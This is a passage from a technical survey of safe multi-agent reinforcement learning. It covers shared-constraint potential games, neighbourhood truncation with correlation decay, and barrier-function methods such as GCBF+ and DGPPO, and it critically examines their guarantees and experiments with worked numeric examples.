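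In the power example, both agents start out using no power. The second agent could gain 32 by taking all 8 units, while the first could gain only 8 by taking 4. The second agent's change takes effect, leaving no units for the first. The procedure is safe throughout but ends at one of the wasteful equilibria. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that it may not find the equilibrium with the highest potential.

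A safe starting point can be hard to find. With separable dynamics and additive costs, each agent can minimise its own cost, but in general the agents have to solve a joint problem. The single-agent solver must also return policies that are strictly within the limit. If it tolerates small violations, the procedure can get stuck at an unsafe policy.

When the agents don't know the transition probabilities, they have to try out policies. With a simulator that they can start in any state, the number of samples they need grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the error. Without one, it grows as 1/ε⁵ if they must stay safe while exploring, so halving the error takes 32 times as many samples. Safety again refers to the expected cost of each policy, not to individual episodes.

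In a test with known transitions, two agents crossed a 4 × 4 grid and had to keep the expected number of collisions at or below 0.1. They started without collisions and ended close to the limit. In a congestion game with eight agents, the expected cost also rose from zero to near its limit of 0.5.

### Changing at the same time

Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, do without turns. Every agent sees the common state, its own actions and rewards, and one shared cost. In each round, the agents approximately solve a version of the problem that penalises moving far from the current joint policy π′:

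minimise Φ(π) + ‖π − π′‖²/(2η)  subject to  C(π) + ‖π − π′‖²/(2η) + β ≤ d

The problem is written in terms of losses, so a lower Φ is better. The size of the joint change counts as an additional cost, so large changes need a large margin, and β keeps some margin in reserve. With a suitable η, both expressions are convex, which makes each round's problem manageable.

The agents don't know one another's policies, so they can't calculate the size of the joint change. Instead, they repeatedly estimate the shared cost. While the estimate is within a tolerance that tightens over time, each agent takes a small step to improve its own result. When the estimate is too high, they all take steps to lower the cost. Two agents can therefore still use the same margin at the same time and correct the excess only afterwards. The analysis also assumes that all agents pick the same intermediate policy at random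 at the end of each round, which requires a shared random draw.

The agents must start from a safe policy, and a small joint change to any safe policy must be able to create some safety margin. Under these conditions, at least one round produces a policy that is safe and within ε of an equilibrium. With sampled data, this holds only in expectation, and the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε⁷. The theorem doesn't specify which round this is or guarantee safety at the intermediate steps. In one test, two, four or eight factories chose between clean and dirty production, subject to a minimum output requirement. Jordan and colleagues report that the factories approximately met this requirement.

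A later method prevents the overshoot instead of correcting it. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, let each agent improve

own reward + η · log(remaining margin)

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the margin approaches zero, which pushes the agents away from the limit. Their common step size is at most the remaining margin divided by 2nL², where L bounds how quickly rewards and constraints change. Dividing by n prevents the agents from using the same margin twice. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that at least half of the margin remains after each simultaneous update. In the opening example, the cost could rise from 6 to at most 8, then to at most 9, and so on, without reaching the limit of 10.

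This guarantee holds throughout learning without messages between agents, as long as each agent observes the shared margin. To maintain it, the agents must take small steps when the group is large or the limit is close. They need about 1/ε³ rounds, compared with 1/ε² for similar games without shared constraints. They also have to start from a safe point, which is NP-hard to find in general. In a routing test with five agents and limits on two links, the traffic stayed within the limits at every iteration.

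So far, the proof covers only one-shot games in which each agent knows exactly how its own choice affects its reward and the constraints. It also requires rewards and constraints to be concave in each agent's own strategy, and in Markov games they aren't generally concave in an agent's policy. Jordan and Kamgarpour name Markov games and noisy estimates as open problems.

### When one agent must be able to restore safety

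In *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025) combine an oracle with a changing penalty, as Das and colleagues do, but their final output is a policy drawn at random from all rounds. The stated guarantee applies only to this output and allows constraint violations during learning.

It depends on a strict version of Slater's condition, in which each agent must be able to bring the joint cost below the limit by changing only its own policy, whatever the others do. Alatur and colleagues make a similar assumption for unknown environments. The condition is rarely realistic for a large population with a shared budget. If each of 1,000 agents can use between 0 and 1 unit, the other 999 can together use 999 units, so the budget must be larger than 999 and the constraint would rule out almost nothing.

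Prices can be unreliable even when this condition holds. Suppose the two robots that can move a box only by pushing together have an average power budget of 1.2 units instead of 1. Either robot can now restore safety by resting, since the other uses at most 1 unit. Independent robots do best by each pushing with probability 0.6, which succeeds 36% of the time, but the lowest upper bound that any price gives on their success rate is 60%. If the oracle always returns the best equilibrium, the price settles around 1/2, and both robots push in about 60% of the rounds, using 2 units in total each time. A policy drawn at random from these rounds is unsafe about 60% of the time, however long the training lasts. This contradicts the bound that Feng and colleagues state for the expected violation.

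### States from which the group can stay safe

All these methods limit an expected cost or a static quantity. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) requires a constraint h(x) ≥ 0 to hold in every state x the group visits. A state can satisfy this constraint and still make a later violation unavoidable. A car 10 metres from a wall and moving at 20 metres per second hasn't crashed, but if it needs 25 metres to stop, no action can prevent the crash.

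The agents therefore have to stay within a controlled invariant set, a set of safe states from which some joint policy can keep the group safe forever. To identify one, Li and Azizan define the safety value of a joint policy as the worst discounted constraint value on its future path:

V(x) = minₜ γₕᵗ⁺¹ h(xₜ)

If V(x) is at least zero, the policy keeps the group safe from x onwards. Each agent has a safety policy, which it uses to raise V(x), and a task policy, which earns reward. The agents improve their safety policies one at a time, so the work per round grows linearly with the number of agents instead of exponentially.

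The resulting set can be smaller than necessary. Suppose a package is drifting towards an obstacle and two robots can stop it only by pushing together. If neither robot's safety policy pushes, neither robot can improve the outcome by changing its policy alone. The procedure may then treat a collision as unavoidable, although the robots could still prevent it together. Li and Azizan prove only that the safety policies reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no single agent can make the group safer by changing its own policy.

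The task policies also change one at a time. Inside the set, an agent may choose any action that keeps the next state in the set, given the other agents' actions, including any changed earlier in the round. For example, if two cars are waiting at a junction, car 1 may switch to going. Car 2 then has to keep waiting, because going would cause a crash. Outside the set, the agents follow their safety policies.

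If the calculations are exact, every intermediate task policy keeps the group within the set identified so far, and the algorithm converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium. Li and Azizan assume that the current state and the joint action fully determine the next state. Each agent's safety also depends on the others choosing exactly the actions it expects. If car 1 has switched to waiting and car 2 to going, a random exploratory move by car 1 can still cause a crash.

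The practical algorithm, MADAC, replaces the exact values with neural networks and so loses the guarantee. The formula for V makes it particularly sensitive to errors. Along a path that is safe forever, the discounted constraint values shrink towards zero, so V is exactly zero throughout the set. A slightly negative estimate makes a safe state look unsafe, and a slightly positive one can make an unsafe state look safe. Li and Azizan leave out a term that other researchers include in the formula, but note that their method also works with it. In their tests, MADAC earned much more reward than earlier algorithms and had fewer violations.

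The gap between exact and learned sets remains in more recent work. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses the same kind of set for a single agent and states that its learned version only approximates the safety mechanism. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues consider the guarantees of constrained optimisation too soft for strict safety and use barrier functions instead. Constraints can also conflict, even if an agent could satisfy each one separately. For example, a drone between two others may have room to avoid either one but not both. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) addresses this problem and notes that it arises even when each agent moves in a simple way.

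## Letting each agent see only its neighbourhood

To check whether a policy change is safe, an agent needs an estimate of future cost, which generally depends on what every other agent does. In a city of a thousand cars, no car can collect the states and actions of the other 999 at every step, but it could ignore distant cars if they have little effect on its own cost. Several methods therefore give each agent only the information in its κ-hop neighbourhood, which contains all agents within κ links of it in the interaction network. In a single line of agents, κ = 3 covers the agent itself and three others on each side.

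### How fast influence fades

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be agent i's expected discounted cost if the group takes joint action a in state s and then follows its current policies. Correlation decay, also known as the exponential decay property, requires that

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s′, a′)| ≤ cρ^(κ+1)

for every κ and any two situations that differ only beyond κ hops from agent i. Here c is a constant and ρ lies between 0 and 1, so each further hop multiplies the largest possible influence by ρ. An agent can then use a truncated Qᵢ that depends only on its neighbourhood. Whatever fixed states and actions it fills in for the agents further away, the error is at most cρ^(κ+1).

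Discounting provides some decay for free. Suppose each agent's next state depends only on itself and its direct neighbours, and each policy looks only at its own state. An effect then travels one hop per time step, so an agent κ + 1 hops away can't change agent i's cost until κ + 1 steps later. As *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) notes, the condition therefore holds in discounted problems with ρ = γ. The constant c is the largest cost per step divided by 1 − γ, which is also the highest total cost possible. The table gives the largest error as a percentage of c:

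| Hops κ | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Influence halves with each hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 98% | 25% |
| 3 | 66% | 96% | 6% |
| 10 | 31% | 90% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 60% | practically 0 |

Discounting alone shrinks the error very slowly when γ is close to 1. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, calculate that with γ = 0.99 it takes about 458 hops to bring the error down to 1%. If the system halves every disturbance at each hop, about 7 are enough. When the constraint limits a long-run average, as in the power-sharing problem of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, there is no discounting, so *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) must rely on a separate condition on the dynamics.

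Influence also travels faster when policies look further. If a policy reacts to agents up to κπ hops away, a disturbance can cross κπ + 1 hops in one step: one through the dynamics and the rest through what agents see. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) takes this into account and proves an error of at most

2r̄γ^⌈κ/(κπ+1)⌉ / (1 − γ)

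where r̄ is the largest reward or cost per step and the brackets mean rounding up. With κ = 20 and κπ = 4, the exponent is only 4. If the policies look as far as the estimates do, so that κπ = κ, the exponent is 1 for every κ, and widening both together doesn't improve the bound at all.

### Constraints on how an agent spends its time

Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, combine truncation with prices. Each agent i has an occupancy measure νᵢ over its own states and actions. The problem is

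maximise (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ(νᵢ)  subject to  gᵢ(νᵢ) ≥ 0 for every agent i

The constraints are local but still linked, because the other agents' behaviour affects νᵢ through the dynamics.

The functions fᵢ and gᵢ need not be sums of rewards or costs. One constraint in the tests sets a minimum entropy for the agent's own states, which forces it to spread its time across them. Another limits entropy to keep a policy predictable, which Ying and colleagues recommend for driving near people. Standard learning algorithms need a reward for each step, and an entropy doesn't provide one. The method therefore uses a shadow reward, the derivative of gᵢ with respect to νᵢ. For entropy, a state that takes up a share d of the agent's time has a shadow reward of −ln d − 1. That is 3.6 for a state with 1% of the time and −0.5 for one with 60%, so the agent learns to visit rare states more often. This changes the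 shares, so the agent has to recalculate the shadow rewards every round.

A round has three stages:

1. The agents run their current policies. Each estimates νᵢ, the value of its constraint and its shadow rewards from its own record, then works with its neighbours to estimate truncated Q-values for fᵢ and gᵢ.
2. Each agent sets its price to λᵢ = −ηgᵢ/n, or to 0 if this is negative, or to a fixed maximum if it is higher than that.
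3. Each agent sends its price and estimates to the agents within κ hops. It then changes its policy to raise the estimated reward plus the priced safety scores, added up over its neighbourhood.

The multiplier in the second stage doesn't carry over from earlier rounds, so it drops to zero as soon as the agent meets its constraint. Under the usual update, it can stay positive after the agents have returned to their budget. A constraint that needs a permanent multiplier of λ therefore settles at a shortfall of nλ/η in the second stage. With 20 agents, η = 100 and a multiplier of 1, the shortfall is 0.2. In the theory, η can grow with the cube root of the number of rounds, so halving this shortfall takes eight times as many rounds.

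### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Ying and colleagues measure progress by how much a small policy change could still raise the Lagrangian and how much a small price change could still lower it. They add the squares of the two. With exact estimates, at least one of T rounds brings this sum down to the order of

T^(−2/3) + φ^(2κ)

where φ is the factor by which influence shrinks per hop. Eight times as many rounds make the first term four times smaller, but only a larger neighbourhood reduces the second. With sampled data, reaching a value of ε takes about 1/ε^3.5 samples, so halving ε takes 11 times as many.

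The theorem concerns a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer help. This may not be the best policy, which is NP-hard to find in general. In Example 1 of Chen and colleagues, the two agents are at a stationary point when both choose at random, but they could earn more reward without violating the safety constraints.

A stationary point may not be safe either. If an agent's Lagrange multiplier has reached its maximum while its constraint is still violated, a small change in the multiplier can't lower the Lagrangian, and the point counts as stationary. Ying and colleagues assume that some stationary point has all multipliers below the maximum, but not that the algorithm finds it. The Lagrangian also divides each constraint by n, which hides individual violations in large groups. With a thousand agents, a stationarity error of 0.01 in the multipliers can still leave one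 agent 10 short of its constraint.

The decay condition behind the theorem is demanding. Let Mᵢⱼ be the most that agent j's state and action can change agent i's next-state probabilities, adding up the absolute changes, so that the maximum is 2. Ying and colleagues require

Σⱼ e^(ω·distance(i, j)) Mᵢⱼ ≤ χ < 2/γ

for every agent i and some ω > 0, and φ is then e^(−ω). The sum includes agent i itself. If a robot's own move fully determines its next position, Mᵢᵢ is already 2. With γ = 0.99 the limit is 2.02, which leaves 0.02 for everyone else. For influence to halve with each hop, all direct neighbours together could then shift the robot's next-state probabilities by only half a percentage point.

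Even this condition doesn't seem to be enough, because it restricts the dynamics but still lets policies react to anything within κ hops. Suppose agent i copies the state of an agent exactly κ hops away, and that state depends on an agent one hop further out. The outer agent then affects agent i's next action, however large κ is. This path of influence slows the decay in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and the conditions Ying and colleagues state for their error bound don't rule it out.

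Policies that react less to more distant agents would help. Ying and colleagues assume this elsewhere, to bound what agents lose by using κ-hop policies instead of policies that depend on every agent. If a policy's reaction halves with each hop, with a constant of 1, it takes 24 hops for their bound to guarantee an error of at most 1% in νᵢ for a thousand agents with γ = 0.99.

The experiments went better than these bounds suggest. In Pistonball, a row of 20 pistons has to move a ball from right to left, and each piston sees the ball only when it is nearby. With entropy constraints, κ = 3 needed fewer iterations than κ = 1, but both performed about equally well. With κ = 1, a piston's neighbourhood includes at most two of the other 19, so this is evidence that truncation can work. However, a piston can vary its movements whatever distant pistons do, so the test doesn't show how well truncation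 works when distant agents can break a constraint. On problems with ordinary rewards and costs, the method also outperformed centralised and decentralised versions of MAPPO-Lagrangian.

### Scalable MAPPO-Lagrangian

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply truncation to methods in which agents update their policies one after another. The sequential safety test of Gu and colleagues uses cost advantages that depend on the whole group. Zhang and colleagues replace these with truncated advantages and, under two assumptions about correlation decay, bound the information lost. Each agent's local objective combines this bound with the usual limit on policy changes. In outline, the agent has to keep the following sum within the budget:

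old cost + estimated effect in the neighbourhood + allowance for the policy change + allowance for truncation

Zhang and colleagues prove that the joint reward improves and the constraints hold if agents with κ-hop policies update in sequence on this basis.

The last allowance can be large, because an error of ε in the advantage recurs at every step and can change the total cost by ε/(1 − γ). With the margin of 4 from the earlier example, γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, the advantage error must stay below 0.04. Even if influence halves with each hop, the neighbourhood must extend at least 11 hops. With a smaller neighbourhood, the agent either rejects safe changes or leaves out the allowance and loses the guarantee.

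The practical algorithm, Scalable MAPPO-Lagrangian, presumably enforces safety less strictly. If it replaces the safety test with a penalty, as MAPPO-Lagrangian does, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Zhang and colleagues show the effect of κ on three tasks with simulated robots. By the usual naming scheme of these tasks, the first number is the number of agents:

| Task | Agents |
|---|---|
| Ant, 4 × 2 | 4, each controlling two joints |
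| ManyAgent Ant, 2 × 4 | 2, each controlling four segments |
| Coupled HalfCheetah, p1p | 2, each controlling one of two linked robots |

With κ of 3 or more, performance improved considerably, and in some tasks it matched or came close to MAPPO-Lagrangian, whose critic uses the global state, or exceeded it. But in any connected team of four, all agents are within three hops of each other, and in a team of two, they are within one. If κ counts distances between joints instead of agents, three hops probably still cover much of the robot. The result may therefore show only that the method works when truncation removes little. These three tasks are too small to support Kushwaha and colleagues' description of the results as promising for large multi-agent environments.

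### Where distant agents matter

Decay is most plausible when a physical effect weakens as it travels. *Signal attenuation enables scalable decentralized multi-agent reinforcement learning over networks* (2025) derives the truncation error from physics instead of assuming it. In its model, actions don't affect how the network's state evolves, so distant transmitters matter only through interference. If ignoring transmitters beyond κ hops changes a single reward by at most G, the total error is at most 2mG/(1 − ρ), where m and ρ describe how quickly the influence of the network's starting state fades.

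Whether G is small depends on both the number of transmitters and their distance. Ying and colleagues cite wireless signals as an example of exponential decay, but in open space a signal's power falls only with the square of the distance. If transmitters are spread evenly over a plain, each doubling of the radius adds the same amount of interference, so the total never levels off. Obstacles and absorption make the decay steeper. The number of agents also matters in *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where the decay from discounting is enough on its own only if (Δ − 1)ρ < 1, with Δ the largest number of neighbours of any agent. This holds when the agents form a line. With three neighbours per agent and policies that depend only on the agent's own state, it requires γ < 1/2.

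When agents share a resource, distance is not a useful guide to which ones affect each other. If a thousand buildings share a power limit, a kilowatt counts equally wherever it is used, and a building that sees three neighbours on each side sees 0.7% of the group, counting itself. *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2025) gives a similar example from advertising. A person becomes less likely to pass on a rumour as the share of the whole population that already knows it rises, so everyone affects everyone else within one step.

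Cascades are harder to recognise, because every single interaction is local. In the epidemic model of Sinha and colleagues, an infected agent recovers with probability δ per step and infects each susceptible neighbour with probability β. If everyone has four neighbours, the expected number of infections initially multiplies by about

1 − δ + 4β

per step. With δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1 this is 1.2, and infections grow. Full control measures can reduce β by 90%, which brings the factor down to 0.84, and outbreaks die out. So the same network can have strong decay or none, depending on the policy that the agents happen to have at that point in training.

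### Safe in the neighbourhood, unsafe in fact

Suppose each reservoir in a line passes a flood wave to the next in one step, and κ is 3. The last reservoir's discounted flood cost must be at most 1. A large release ten links upstream reaches it after ten steps and keeps it above its limit for five steps, giving a discounted cost of 4.4 with γ = 0.99. If the last reservoir's truncated estimate assumes ordinary water levels beyond three hops, the estimated cost is 0 and the constraint appears to be satisfied.

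The upstream reservoir has no incentive to hold back either, because its update doesn't include flooding ten links away. Under the method of Ying and colleagues, the last reservoir would measure the violation after it occurs and raise its penalty. But only reservoirs within three hops receive that penalty, and they may be unable to stop the wave. If they can't, the penalty climbs to its maximum while the floods continue.

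Many effects that are negligible on their own can together do the same damage. An estimate learned from real runs already includes the usual effect of distant agents, but not the effect of changes in their policies. If 990 distant agents each change their policy in a way that adds 0.002 to one agent's cost, that cost rises by 1.98.

The designer can guard against this by lowering the budget by the largest possible truncation error. If only discounting provides decay, with γ = 0.99 and κ = 3, the designer must subtract 96% of the highest possible cost, and hardly any budget is that large. The error also grows with the price. Dai and colleagues prove a bound for their truncated Q-functions that is proportional to R + λₘₐₓC, where R and C are the largest reward and constraint values per step and λₘₐₓ is the highest price. The estimates can therefore be least accurate when a constraint is violated,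 or close to it, and prices are high as a result.

### Checking the assumption instead of making it

Older conditions for decay without discounting add up how strongly all agents can influence one agent's next state, assuming the worst possible actions, and require the sum to be below 1. Chakraborty and colleagues show that this can greatly overstate the influence between agents. Suppose agent 2's next state always copies agent 1's last action. Under worst-case actions, the two are fully coupled. But if a change in agent 1's state shifts its action probabilities by only 10 percentage points, a disturbance to that state reaches agent 2 with a strength of at most 0.1.

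Their condition therefore includes the policy. They build a matrix

H = Eˢ + EᵃΠ

where Eˢ measures how strongly each agent's state affects the others' next states directly, Eᵃ does the same for actions, and Π measures how strongly policies react to states. Decay holds if the largest eigenvalue of H is below 1, or below 1/γ with discounting. The agents can make Π smaller by acting more randomly. For a common type of policy with a temperature τ that sets the amount of randomness, Π is at most proportional to 1/τ. The loss in reward grows with τ, and in a safety problem randomness can be dangerous in itself: a car that brakes at random is less sensitive to distant traffic but hardly safer.

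For large populations, the eigenvalue test can be too lenient. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each influence their own next state with strength 0.6, and agent 1 also influences agent 2 with strength 0.6. The pair fails the older test because 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, but passes the eigenvalue test because the largest eigenvalue is 0.6. If the pair is extended to a long one-way chain, the largest eigenvalue is still 0.6, but the bound on an agent's total effect d links downstream is 2.5 × 1.5^d, which reaches 144 at ten links. The theorem still holds because its error bound contains a constant that, in such a chain, grows rapidly with the number of agents. The older test rejects the chain, which is the safer result here.

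The agents can compute a truncated bound on their own influence in κ rounds of messages if they know the entries of H and how much the reward varies. The value estimates used in the improvement theorem are not yet local in the general model, and Chakraborty and colleagues leave that problem to later work.

Sinha and colleagues look for signs that distant effects will be strong. They approximate the dynamics near a normal state, such as one without infections, by a linear system and calculate its largest eigenvalue, which is 1 − δ + 4β in the example with four neighbours. In their experiments, this eigenvalue was strongly correlated with long-range effects. Their own method avoids truncation during training by using a central critic with information from the whole network, though each agent still chooses its actions from its neighbourhood alone. This method did substantially better than standard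 MAPPO on epidemic and rumour tasks. An agent trained this way can learn to contain an outbreak early because of the outbreak's effects on people far away, but in operation it still can't see an outbreak that starts more than κ hops away.

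## Breaking a constraint into pairs of agents

A rule against collisions splits exactly into one constraint per pair of agents so, unlike with a shared power limit, an agent can ignore others that are too far away to hit it soon. But both agents in a pair affect the distance between them, so they have to divide the responsibility for keeping it safe. Each agent also belongs to several pairs, whose constraints can conflict.

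### A speed limit that depends on the gap

Suppose two vehicles drive towards each other on a straight track. Let h be the gap between them minus a required margin, so that the pair is safe while h ≥ 0. A barrier function turns this requirement on the state into a condition on actions:

ḣ + αh ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The condition allows the gap to shrink, but only more slowly as h approaches zero. If the condition always holds, h never falls below h(0)e^(−αt), so a pair that starts safe stays safe.

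If the vehicles approach each other at speeds v₁ and v₂, h shrinks at the closing speed v₁ + v₂, and the condition becomes

v₁ + v₂ ≤ αh

If α = 1 per second, the vehicles may approach each other at up to 4 metres per second when h = 4 metres, and at up to 1 metre per second when h = 1 metre.

Neither vehicle can check this sum alone. If each assumes that the other is standing still, both may drive at 4 metres per second, and they close at 8. As with a shared budget, they have used the same margin twice. A common solution is to give each vehicle half of the condition:

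v₁ ≤ αh/2 and v₂ ≤ αh/2

The halves add up to the full condition, so each vehicle may now drive at 2 metres per second without knowing the other's speed, provided the other keeps to its half. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) uses this split for the hand-made barriers in its tests. An obstacle can't take a share, so the vehicle has to meet the whole condition itself.

Splitting the limit equally can waste some of the margin. If vehicle 2 has parked, vehicle 1 still has to stay below 2 metres per second, although any speed below 4 would be safe. The vehicles could instead split the limit into 3 and 1, as long as both use the same split.

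### When brakes are limited

Most vehicles can't change their speed instantly. They control acceleration, so the barrier has to include the closing speed. Let g be the gap minus the margin and w the closing speed. A common hand-made choice is h = α₀g − w, where α₀ is another positive constant. Since g shrinks at the rate w, the barrier condition becomes

ẇ ≤ αα₀g − (α + α₀)w

With both constants at 1 per second, a gap of 4 metres and a closing speed of 4 m/s, the right-hand side is 4 − 8 = −4. The closing speed must therefore fall at 4 m/s², so if the two vehicles split the braking equally, each must brake at 2 m/s².

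This barrier does not account for how hard the vehicles can brake. Suppose each can brake at no more than 1.5 m/s². At a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, h is zero, which counts as safe. But the vehicles need 10²/(2 × 3) = 16.7 metres to stop, so they will violate the margin whatever they do. The function is not a valid barrier, because no available action satisfies its condition there.

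A better function compares the gap g with the braking distance. If each vehicle can decelerate at u, the closing speed must not exceed √(4ug), which is 7.7 metres per second when the gap is 10 metres. Zhang and colleagues tested an existing controller of this kind, in which a vehicle brakes as hard as it can whenever it can't satisfy all its conditions. Nearly all vehicles avoided collisions, but many never reached their goals.

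### Conflicts and deadlocks

Equal halves can fail when there are three vehicles on the track. Suppose the middle one stands still while the outer two approach it from either side, each with a gap of 4 metres and a speed of 4 metres per second. Each neighbouring pair again has to reduce its closing speed at 4 m/s². Under equal halves, the middle vehicle must accelerate at 2 m/s² to the right, away from its left neighbour, and at 2 m/s² to the left, away from its right neighbour, which is impossible. The conflict comes from how the vehicles divide responsibility, because outer vehicles with strong enough brakes can satisfy both pairs by braking at 4 m/s² while the middle one stays still.

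Agents can also get stuck without any conflict. Suppose two robots meet in a narrow corridor while heading for opposite ends. A safety filter replaces each robot's planned action with the closest action that meets the barrier condition. As the robots approach the margin, the permitted speed falls towards zero. Reversing would also be safe, but it is further from the plan than stopping, so neither robot reverses and neither reaches its destination. In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) attribute such deadlocks to the filter minimising only the immediate deviation from the plan.

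### Learning one barrier for every agent

Finding a valid barrier by hand is difficult for a drone with complicated dynamics. GCBF+ instead learns a single function that every agent applies to its own surroundings. The input is a graph that links an agent to everything within its sensing radius. A neural network adds up the neighbours' contributions, with weights that fall to zero at the edge of the radius, so the value doesn't jump when a neighbour appears or leaves. The network accepts any number of neighbours, so it can work for a group of any size.

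During training, an agent's state counts as safe if the current policy avoids collisions for a fixed number of steps, 32 in most of the tests. It counts as unsafe if the agent has already collided, and the remaining states get no label. The network learns to give safe states positive values and unsafe ones negative values, and to satisfy the barrier condition. Without the look-ahead, a drone flying too fast to stop would count as safe until it hit something.

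A second network learns the policy by imitating a central optimiser, which finds the safe actions closest to those of a simple goal-seeking controller. In operation, each agent uses only its own observations. It doesn't know what its neighbours are about to do, so the barrier condition depends on them following the same learned policy.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a valid barrier of this form protects a group of any size. The function has to meet the barrier condition everywhere and be non-negative for all agents only when the group is safe. The agents also have to start in a state where the function is non-negative for all of them. The proof doesn't show that a trained network meets the requirements for the function, and the researchers acknowledge that verifying this is difficult, if not impossible.

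The networks were trained with 8 agents and tested with up to 1,024. With more than 1,000 agents, the safety rate stayed above 80%. This rate is the share of agents that never collide during a run, so it doesn't measure how often the whole group stays safe. At 80%, about 205 of 1,024 agents would collide. Even at 98%, about 20 would, and almost every run would violate the joint constraint unless the collisions were concentrated in a few runs.

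Crowding seems to matter more than the number of agents. In one two-dimensional test, 1,024 agents shared a square with sides of 8 units, so each had on average about 12.6 others within its sensing radius of 0.5. In another test, the same number of agents shared a square with sides of 32 units, which left about 0.8 in range, not far from the 0.4 in training. In this larger square, more than 98% of agents reached their goals without a collision, even among 128 obstacles.

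In the crowded tests in *GCBF+*, the share of agents that reached their goals fell as density rose, although the abstract states that high safety doesn't make agents less likely to reach them. Zhang and colleagues suspect deadlocks, which the goal-seeking controller can't resolve. With a standard reinforcement learning method that used a collision penalty, nearly all agents reached their goals, but many more collided. Hand-made barriers with equal halves were about as safe as GCBF+ when α was 0.1, but far fewer agents reached their goals. When α was 1, these barriers required more braking than the vehicles could deliver.

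GCBF+ also worked on real hardware, though with far fewer agents. Six small drones swapped places in 32 trials without a collision.

### Learning the barrier and the task together

The 2025 method, DGPPO, needs neither known dynamics nor a goal-seeking controller. Its barrier B is the worst constraint value an agent will encounter if all agents continue with the current policy. Positive values are unsafe here, so B ≤ 0 means the policy keeps the agent safe from now on. Li and Azizan's safety value is based on a similar idea.

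At each time step, the agents have to satisfy

B(next state) ≤ (1 − a) · B(current state)

With a = 0.3, an agent whose margin is 1 (B = −1) must keep at least 0.7 after the step. With a = 0, it may not lose any margin, and in tests this made the agents too cautious. With a = 1.2, the condition permits B = 0.2, which is unsafe, and the learned policy was unsafe too. Results differed little for values of a between 0 and 1.

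The policy learns from the reward where the condition holds and learns to restore the condition where it fails, much like the primal algorithm of Chen and colleagues. This may help with deadlocks, because the policy learns from later rewards as well as from the immediate step. In the corridor, for example, reversing briefly could lead to higher rewards later.

Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO on seven tasks with three agents, and on one of them also with five and seven. Its safety rate was close to 100% throughout, with the same settings for every task. Methods with fixed penalties or Lagrange multipliers tended to be either safe or good at the task, depending on the values chosen. In a transport task, using the distance constraint itself as the barrier reduced the safety rate by about 15%, which supports learning the barrier. But the safety guarantee doesn't cover random dynamics, and it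 requires the condition to hold in every state, which the researchers acknowledge learning rarely achieves.

Lagrange multipliers are particularly awkward when the constraint allows no violations. The measured violation can't fall below the budget of zero, so the usual update can raise the multiplier but never lower it. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) avoids this by setting an upper limit on the task cost and searching for the lowest limit that a safe policy can meet. Its main theoretical result is that each agent can solve its part of this problem separately during execution. In simulations, the method, Def-MARL, was about as safe as the most cautious alternatives and did the tasks about as well as methods that violated the constraints. It also controlled real drones in collaborative tasks.

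### A fixed controller with a safety theorem

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* leaves safety to a controller with no learned parts. Its method, HMM, adds a learned planner, which gives each agent a nearby target every eight time steps. The controller then steers the agent towards the target while keeping

distance(i, j) ≥ r + d₀ + w²/(2b)

for each of its nearest neighbours. Here r is the safety distance, d₀ a fixed extra margin, w the closing speed and b the pair's combined braking capacity. For the two vehicles above, the last term is the 16.7 metres they need to stop.

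The controller adds a slack variable μ ≥ 0 to each constraint, equal to the margin left before the constraint is violated. This turns the inequality h ≤ 0 into the equation h + μ = 0. The controller removes the part of the planned action that would break the equation and adds a correction if the equation has already stopped holding. It does this with a closed-form formula, whereas a barrier filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. The formula cut the estimated training time from 137 hours to 9.

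The proof tracks the squared error in each agent's equations. Under the controller, this error can't grow, so an agent that starts with zero error always has zero error. Each agent therefore keeps its own constraints, and since these include every relevant pair, the group stays safe. The theorem has several conditions:

- Every agent starts with all its constraints satisfied, including the braking distance.
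- Every agent runs the controller, and its actions affect only its own motion.
- Every agent can satisfy all its constraints at once with the actions available to it.
- Both members of a pair apply the same constraint.
- Every agent observes the positions and velocities of its neighbours.

An agent moving in a plane has two control inputs, so the theorem allows at most two constraints to be at their limits at once. Suppose three neighbours surround an agent at equal angles, all at the minimum distance. If the agent moves away from two of them, it moves towards the third. When too many constraints are at their limits, the controller calculates a least-squares compromise, which can violate some of them.

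The last condition also seems too weak. The required distance depends on the closing speed, so its rate of change depends on the neighbour's acceleration. An agent can't determine this acceleration from positions and velocities, and the neighbour is choosing it at the same moment. The agents would have to exchange their planned actions or estimate them, and an error in the estimate could break the guarantee.

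The formula also relies on both agents braking. If one vehicle in the example doesn't run the controller and keeps its speed, the other needs 33 metres instead of 16.7 to stop the gap from closing.

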